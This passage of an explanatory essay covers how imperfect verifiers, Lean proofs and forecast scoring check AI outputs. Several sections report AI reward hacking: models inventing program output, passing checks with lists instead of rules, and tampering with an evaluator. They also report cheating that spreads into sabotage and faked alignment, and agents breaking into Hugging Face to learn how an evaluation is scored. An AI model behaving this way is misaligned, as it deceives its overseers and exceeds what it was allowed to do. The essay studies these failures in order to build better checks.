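The last two faults each accept a response for containing one word, but they had very different results. Models that earned the reward with "Certainly" put it in front of a normal calculation, which was often right. Models that earned it with "python" wrote a program, did not run it, and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues tested many short phrases as triggers and found that the result depended mostly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers had little effect, because the model stopped using them before it could exploit them.

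So a verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to the damage it will do. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed that range to one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The same fault can also be harmless to a different model. A version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier had no fault.

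False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models did well at arithmetic, but a user who wanted a readable answer in English would have been worse off. Whether a model has worked around a verifier's error or exploited it depends on what the designer wanted.

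These experiments used injected errors on one narrow task, and the errors were completely consistent. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it. Repeated runs and a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier fault that was not deliberately introduced. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it explains nothing, much as a function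 can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs.

Helff and colleagues exposed these lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same response again. A list that mentions train 0 fails once no train has that name, but a rule about red cars still works. On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 responses that passed the first check but failed the second, GPT-5 Mini with high reasoning effort gave 83, and GPT-5 gave 4. Some of the lists were disguised as rules, such as one saying that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name.

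None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR gave such responses, though for OpenAI's models this classification is only presumed. Several RLVR-trained models gave none either, so RLVR does not always lead to this. Better evidence comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model identically, except that one was rewarded by the usual verifier and the other by the verifier with renaming. The first copy's reward kept rising after about step 250, but its score under renaming stopped improving. By step 500, its reward and its score under renaming differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the difference stayed near zero.

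The renaming check closed this loophole. It would still accept a "rule" that listed every feature of each eastbound train, because renaming doesn't change the features. Such a rule would probably fail on trains the model had never seen, so those trains would be a more severe test of whether the model had found the pattern.

### A leak that did little harm

Zhang studied the effects of faults already present in an ordinary test suite. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version adds around 105 more. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang registered the main predictions in advance, repeated the training with five random starting points, and later did the same with two other model families.

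The leaky tests inflated the first copy's training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang used the extra tests to score both copies on problems kept out of training, and the second copy was only 0.20 points ahead. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, so any average harm over this training run was probably below one point. The share of reward that went to false positives did not grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

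The contrast with the arithmetic experiments seems large, but the faults are of different kinds. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so a model could exploit the verifier everywhere with one habit. A program that wrongly passes three tests usually does so only on its own problem, so the model has no habit to carry over to the next. In the most common category of false positive, all 55 distinct wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, and the models made the same kinds of mistake before training.

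Many of the false positives were also not clearly wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 that earned a reward in the first model family and found that 47.6 percent were genuine errors. Some of the others failed the extra tests because of quirks in those tests, so the extra tests are an imperfect standard for the held-out scores too. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, and a more capable model might find a shortcut that works across many problems.

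### Cheating outside the task

Some models can interfere with the check, for instance when they work in the same computing environment as the program that scores them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could alter its evaluator. By the end, it was cheating on 99.9 percent of attempts and solving only 1.2 percent of the problems. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. In another experiment, researchers trained six models to imitate solutions of which only 1.2 percent contained cheating, and two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

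Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) examined whether a model that learns to cheat on its tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage when working as a programming assistant. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks where it could take actions.

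Since the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, we can't estimate from the study how often this would happen otherwise. One remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which suggests that it had spread because the model generalized the idea of breaking the rules more than the particular trick. If so, the study also implies less about leaky tests, where Zhang points out that the wrong programs look like honest attempts. Nobody has tested whether rewarding those programs has wider effects.

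Cheating also distorts evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 percent if those attempts count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures, and 50 percent if the evaluator leaves them out. None of these figures is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly.

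In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had apparently done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Repairing the check

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them in the arithmetic. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward r with:

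corrected reward = (r − f) / (1 − f − n)

With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. Correct answers pass 80 percent of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. Wrong answers pass 10 percent of the time, and their average reward is 0. These averages match a perfect verifier's rewards, but individual rewards vary more, and they vary a great deal when J, the denominator, is small.

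This correction has to come after GRPO compares the responses in a group, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. Cai and colleagues also propose a version that needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by having a language model recheck a small random sample of the rejected answers.

Both versions assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on wording and treat their rates as rough averages in such cases. That may work for a checker that often rejects a certain format, but it can't work for a verifier that accepts everything containing a certain word. Once every response contains the word, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, and no formula can distinguish them. Gupta and Joshi report that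 the second version also failed on wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

Better verifiers, the more obvious remedy, have brought modest gains. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small language model re-examined every answer that the rules rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower. Another verifier was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but improved training by only 0.8 points. Many of the errors it fixed were probably false negatives, which mostly slow training. A language model used as a verifier may also introduce false positives that a policy can exploit, and that harm would outweigh the gain.

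Developers can check test suites for gaps that let faulty programs pass before training begins. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts closely predicted which problems would give false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. Repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false rewards, though in this experiment it would not have made the model much better. The audit finds only mistakes that the untrained model already makes, so it can miss a trick that the model learns later.

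*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the verifier more adversarially, by giving it deliberately varied outputs before any model trains on it. This resembles Popper's active search for a counterexample, applied to the verifier. The method can expose faults such as a code checker accepting printed text as evidence that a function works.

Once training starts, developers can run a second, stricter check that isn't part of the reward and see whether its results diverge from the reward. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the training reward rose steadily, but the renaming check showed that real progress had stopped halfway. Like any held-out test, the second check works only while nobody trains models on it or uses it to select them.

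Developers can also use a trusted check in the reward itself, but only occasionally if it takes a lot of resources. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect one every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. This method is easy to apply to arithmetic, but most of the fields where developers worry about faulty checks have no perfect verifier.

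### Can a fixed check last?

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, claims that no fixed check stays reliable as the model it judges becomes more capable. On this view, repairing a check only postpones its failure, because a more capable model will find whatever faults remain. The check therefore has to improve along with the model.

Helff and colleagues found some support for this. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 never listed the trains, but its successor, OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, did so on 13 of 1,000 problems. GPT-5 Mini gave no such responses at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. The lists were also much more common on the harder problems, where finding a genuine rule takes more work.

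But the strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5, used a list only 4 times, while the weakest of its family used one 368 times. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it can also solve more of the problems without them. Whether exploitation grows therefore depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the model. Zhang's false rewards did not grow over the training run, but the models were small, so this is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

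The claim is also too broad. If a function sorts only three digits, a verifier can try every input, and even a very skilled model can't get a wrong function past it without tampering with the verifier or the test environment. A stronger policy threatens any check that is a proxy for something larger, such as a few tests used to judge whether a function sorts every possible list correctly. A developer would need a proof to cover every list. Most checks that developers use in training are proxies of this kind.

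## Formal proof as the check

A formal proof can establish that a function sorts every possible list, including lists nobody would think to test. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so this check suits outputs from a model nobody has reason to trust. But it covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what people think.

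### How a proof covers every case

A Lean file about the sorting function contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The definitions specify what a list is, what "in order" means and what the function does. The statement is that, for every list, the function returns the same elements in order. The proof derives the statement from the definitions by the rules of logic.

Insertion sort sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element where it belongs. Proving that it works takes two main arguments. First, if the list is empty, the function returns an empty list, which is correct. Second, if the function works for all lists of some length, it also works for lists one element longer, because inserting an element in the right place keeps an ordered list in order and adds nothing else. So the function works for lists of length 0, then 1, then 2, and so on for every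 length.

A proof also avoids the selection problem that weakens tests, because a model can't produce a valid proof that a faulty function is correct, however many times it tries. Failed attempts are evidence about the model's ability but not about whether the theorem is true.

People rarely write out all the elementary steps. They use short commands called tactics, which do things such as simplify an expression or split a problem into cases. Lean turns these commands into a long chain of elementary steps and passes the chain to its kernel, a small program that checks it against fixed rules. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it.

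### What a user must trust

Someone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement, but not the proof's author, the tactics or any accompanying explanation.

Axioms are claims that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows picking an element from any non-empty collection, and the third allows treating equivalent objects as one object. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, accepts a submitted proof only if it uses no axioms beyond these three. Otherwise, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and cite it. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. Lean warns about it, but later lines can still cite the unproved statement as if it were proved.

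The software around the kernel can fail too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20 that could let a tactic report success although no proof had passed the kernel in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. The native_decide command has Lean compile and run a program and accept the result, which means trusting the whole compiler. Compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. Lean's developers and users have since released a stricter checker that limits which axioms a proof can use and forbids risky commands.

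These faults resemble the verifier faults in the previous section, and developers can fix them the same way, by tightening the check. Wrong definitions and statements are harder to catch, because Lean cannot check whether they match what the author meant.

### Training on the kernel's verdict

The kernel's result can also serve as a reward in training. The best-known example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how it works. A language model called the formalizer translates a problem from ordinary mathematical language into a Lean statement. A second model, the solver, then searches for a proof. At each step, it has a set of facts already proved and a goal still to prove, and it chooses a tactic as its next move. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof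 and 0 otherwise. The training method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

The formalizer is needed because people have written far too few problems in Lean to train on. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it supplied about 80 million. Many machine translations contain mistakes, but these do less harm than mistakes in an answer key. After a mistranslation, the solver still receives a definite mathematical statement, and the kernel still checks correctly whether the solver has proved it. A bad translation may waste effort by making the exercise trivial or impossible, but it doesn't reward invalid reasoning.

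When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on those before returning to the original. Some variants may be easy enough to solve, which gives the model successes to learn from.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest. With a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score, although it took up to three days on a problem and the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that Lean's kernel completely eliminates specious reasoning, which is fair as a description of the steps in a proof. The result also depended on the accuracy of the problem statements, which experts had translated into Lean by hand.

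Later systems use more ordinary language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which mixes informal reasoning with pieces of Lean code, and ProofNet++, which passes Lean's error messages back to the model so it can correct its proof. Unlike a verdict of 0 or 1, an error message may help the model find its mistake.

By autumn 2026, such systems could handle research mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal. By 2 October, Axiom Prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of them, and the next two systems for 34 and 33. These theorems already had published proofs, so the systems may not have had to discover the arguments themselves. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI announced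 new results on ten open problems. An internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean, so Lean's kernel checked the same argument that AlphaProof found. When a model writes an argument in English and then translates it into Lean, the translation can differ from the original.

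### Proofs of the wrong statement

A function that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order", and Lean would accept a proof of this. Mathematical statements can also fail to capture what was meant, sometimes because of Lean's conventions. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, though it looks obviously true, because the left side equals 1 when n = 0.

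Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five collections of problems that researchers use to compare provers. They wrote programs that look for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, improper axioms and risky arithmetic, and ran them on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which also had a mechanical proof of a defect. The table shows one version of each collection.

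| Collection | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, for instance that a formula divides by something that might be zero. The total is not a count of faulty problems, because one problem can trigger several warnings and some of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of others. The 398 proven defects are more reliable, but exactly half of them are improper axioms in a single collection, ProverBench.

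The programs also miss errors of meaning. The Lean version of one ProofNet exercise omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs. A ProverBench problem was wrong even before translation, because its source had swapped two variables in the solution of an equation.

Faulty statements can make provers look either worse or better than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, many faulty statements were weaker than the originals and so easier to prove. The provers the researchers tested scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet.

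A weak statement is especially risky when a strong prover works on it, because the prover searches for any proof, and the easiest one may exploit that weakness. The prover Aristotle, working on its own, appeared to solve problem 124 of the hundreds that Paul Erdős left open. But the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof, which the kernel correctly accepted.

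The risk also applies when translation is used to check ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct. This is a poor result for a method that ends in a proof, and mistakes in translation are the most likely explanation.

### Testing a translation

Some translation errors are easy to detect. If a program finds a counterexample to the formal version of a theorem that mathematicians know to be true, the translation is wrong. If it derives a contradiction from the formal version's assumptions, the formal version is vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing satisfies those assumptions.

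An unexpectedly easy proof is also a warning sign. *OpenFrontiers* ran automatic provers on 200 formal statements of research problems, trying both answers for open yes-or-no problems. If a prover had settled an open problem in seconds, the problem's translation into formal language would almost certainly have been wrong. The provers neither proved nor refuted any statement. This rules out gross errors, but the test is not severe, in Popper's sense, against smaller ones, because a subtly weakened version of a hard problem may still be too hard for simple automation. *OpenFrontiers* also obtained complete Lean proofs for 50 of the problems that mathematicians had already solved. These show that the statements are provable, but a statement that is too weak would be provable too.

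Another check compares a new translation with one that people trust. A measure called BEq counts two formal statements as equivalent if a program can derive each from the other. The comparison depends on the trusted version being right. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found formalization mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8 percent) in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. Comparing new translations with those entries would have marked correct ones as wrong.

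Language models can look for mistakes in meaning. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known errors, it found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of the errors it reported were real. It can therefore narrow down what people need to read, but it can't replace human readers.

Experts' translations also need this kind of check. The 50 *Annals* statements had already been formalized and reviewed by hand when the team ran several audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models found mistakes in 11 of the statements. For another seven, they found that the published papers had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. The team confirmed and corrected the problems before release. In FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 such corrections by October 2026.

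An error rate of 11 in 50 reviewed statements is high, but checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. A theorem that fits on a page may have a proof of a million lines, and a person needs to read only that page and the definitions it relies on.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that breakdown is possible, and it published a written proof and a Lean formalization. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving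 problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

The exact statement matters here as well. The official description of the problem lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI claims the two that allow an outside force on the fluid. In its theorem, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force pushes it, and the fluid's speed becomes unlimited at a definite time. People who read only that "fluids can blow up" might assume that no force is needed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that stronger result, blowup without an outside force, on 20 November.

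OpenAI described its Lean files as formalizations of the results in its paper, but in October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two do not match. They first illustrate how this can happen with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who treated the Lean check as a check of the original proof would have accepted a faulty argument.

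In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure also differs, and the Lean proof uses a different argument for it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the mismatch in less than four minutes. OpenAI had used the same model for the formalization, so a similar comparison would have taken little effort.

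These differences do not refute the theorem, since Lean accepted a complete proof of it by a somewhat different route. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians learn from the written version and may use its lemmas in their own work. No machine has verified the lemma with four derivatives, so it needs ordinary peer review.

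Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. People can still check a particular translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did. *Unit* (2026) suggests making that easier by giving a formal proof the same named steps as a detailed written one, so that a reader can compare them. Matching names do not guarantee that the contents agree.

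### Hundreds of manuscripts, partly checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors and promised to correct them quickly.

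Corrections followed within a day. According to Mint, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in the remaining 719 manuscripts had a formalization. Most therefore still depended on people reading the argument.

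Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, because it checks every sign. But an unfaithful translation might have silently corrected the sign, leaving the error in the manuscript. A Lean proof also can't show that a result is new or interesting, or that its citations are right.

OpenAI also made claims about the model, which a proof cannot support. It said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The theorems can be true even if OpenAI's account of how the model produced them is wrong.

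Later announcements made the division of labour clearer. The computer checks the logic, and people check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, which a computer cannot settle. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean version to around a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the formal statement matched this half of the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet made public.

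Ten days later, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians soon confirmed with several different checkers that every step was valid. The proof would still fail if the formal statement didn't match the real hypothesis, which the article overlooks when it says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. As of 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the two match, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. A mismatch seems unlikely, because the hypothesis is short and well known. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said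 that he was 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof.

The new Navier–Stokes paper had weaker support. It depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, and nobody else had checked the claim.

Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. A conventional proof persuades people because they can follow it, so it normally gives them both a reason to believe the theorem and an explanation of why it is true. A 17-million-line proof gives them a very good reason to believe the theorem, but perhaps no explanation for some time.

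### Programs that come with proofs

The same method applies to software. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, a programmer writes the specification next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets it. The solver often needs hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. Verus works similarly for Rust programs, and Lean can prove facts about programs written in Lean. A language model can write both the code and the hints, and if the proof succeeds, nobody needs to trust the model.

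Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so the gaps do not come only from the languages. The best success rate on an easier task, supplying the missing hints for existing Dafny programs, rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. The Lean figure in particular is probably out of date, given what provers achieved in Lean during 2026.

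Those tasks came with a specification, but in *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues also had models write their own. A specification counted as good only if it was sound (it accepted no wrong outputs) and complete (it accepted all correct ones). The best model wrote such a specification for only about half of the problems.

A model that writes both the program and the specification can pass the proof assistant's check without producing anything useful. Its specification for sorting could require only that the output be in order, or could promise correct results only for inputs that cannot exist. A developer can catch many such cases by testing the specification. For the input 3, 1, 2, a good specification accepts 1, 2, 3 and rejects both the empty list and 1, 2. These tests can miss errors, but a short specification is easier to examine than a long program.

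### Proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop the necessary tools.

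Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank. The world model is a set of equations for the tank's temperature, and the specification requires it to stay below 80 degrees. A proof may show that the controller keeps the temperature below 80 in every case the equations allow. But if the equations assume that valves always close and one sticks, the tank may overheat even though the proof is valid.

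In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof establishes facts about a model, and nobody can prove that the model matches the physical world. The dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that he says nobody can model accurately enough. He adds that even a good model needs measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. He doubts that more capable AI will remove these obstacles soon.

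The first point is right, but it applies to all engineering. Bridge designers calculate with models they cannot prove accurate, and they allow for this with safety margins. A world model can include margins too. The equations for the tank could let the valve take anywhere from zero to five seconds to close, and a proof that holds for the whole range covers any real valve that stays within it. A monitor could also compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. This limits the damage from a bad model if the disagreement shows up in time, which is plausible for a slowly heating tank but much less plausible for a new virus.

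Dickson's point about complexity is harder to answer. Wider margins make a model more likely to cover what happens, but they also make it harder to prove that anything useful is safe. If the model of a human body allows almost any response to a new molecule, nobody can prove that the molecule is harmless. The proposal is therefore most convincing for software and machines that engineers understand well, and least convincing for the biological and social dangers that make people want guarantees.

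Even for the tank, "the valve always closes within five seconds" is a falsifiable claim about a piece of equipment, not a theorem, and engineers have to test it by watching valves close.

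## Forecasts and experiments as the check

To check a claim about the world, someone has to decide beforehand what to observe, when to observe it, and which results would count against the claim. "The valves are reliable" doesn't specify any of these, but "none of the 40 valves will take more than five seconds to close in Tuesday's test" specifies all three. The checker then only has to wait if the claim is a forecast, but a hypothesis about how something works requires someone to work out what it implies and test that.

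### Scoring a probability

Useful forecasts are often probabilities, and a single outcome can't contradict a probability. If a model says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 percent, a dry day doesn't prove it wrong. A checker can still score the forecast. The most common method, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

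penalty = (q − y)²

A forecast of 70 percent costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Suppose the true chance of rain really is 70 percent. Then the expected penalty for reporting q is:

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

If a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely and the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for reporting 50 percent, and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this strictly proper because forecasters expect to do best only by reporting exactly what they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so the rule would reward exaggeration. A rule that rewarded forecasters for being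 on the right side of 50 percent would give forecasts of 51 and 99 percent the same score.

A proper rule rewards both honesty and knowledge. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30 percent of days, and forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning, is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. But they will score worse than a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore usually report the Brier score together with a calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

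### Training on resolved questions

Since the penalty needs only a forecast and an outcome, it can serve as the reward in RLVR. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy and sell shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. The share price therefore acts as the crowd's probability. The model received each question with news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It went through the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes.

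Standard GRPO worked badly here because it rescales rewards, which can stop a proper scoring rule from being proper. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and the model writes two forecasts, 90 percent and 100 percent. The 100 percent forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90 percent forecast scores better on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. The 100 percent forecast is better nine times out of ten, so its average advantage is +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

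In the experiment, 39.3 percent of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and some were exactly 0 for events that were merely unlikely. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, that share fell to 7.9 percent, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched languages. They then added penalties for such output and 100,000 questions generated from news. The table shows scores on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better in both columns, and always answering 50 percent would give a Brier score of 0.25.

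| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with another method (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model. Its lead over o1 was small, and significant only for the version that combined seven forecasts. The market was far better than any of them. In a simulation, the seven-forecast version still made $52 from one-share bets costing $433 in total, mostly on questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent. On those questions, its forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect, but its bets did no better than chance when the price was nearer 0 or 100 percent.

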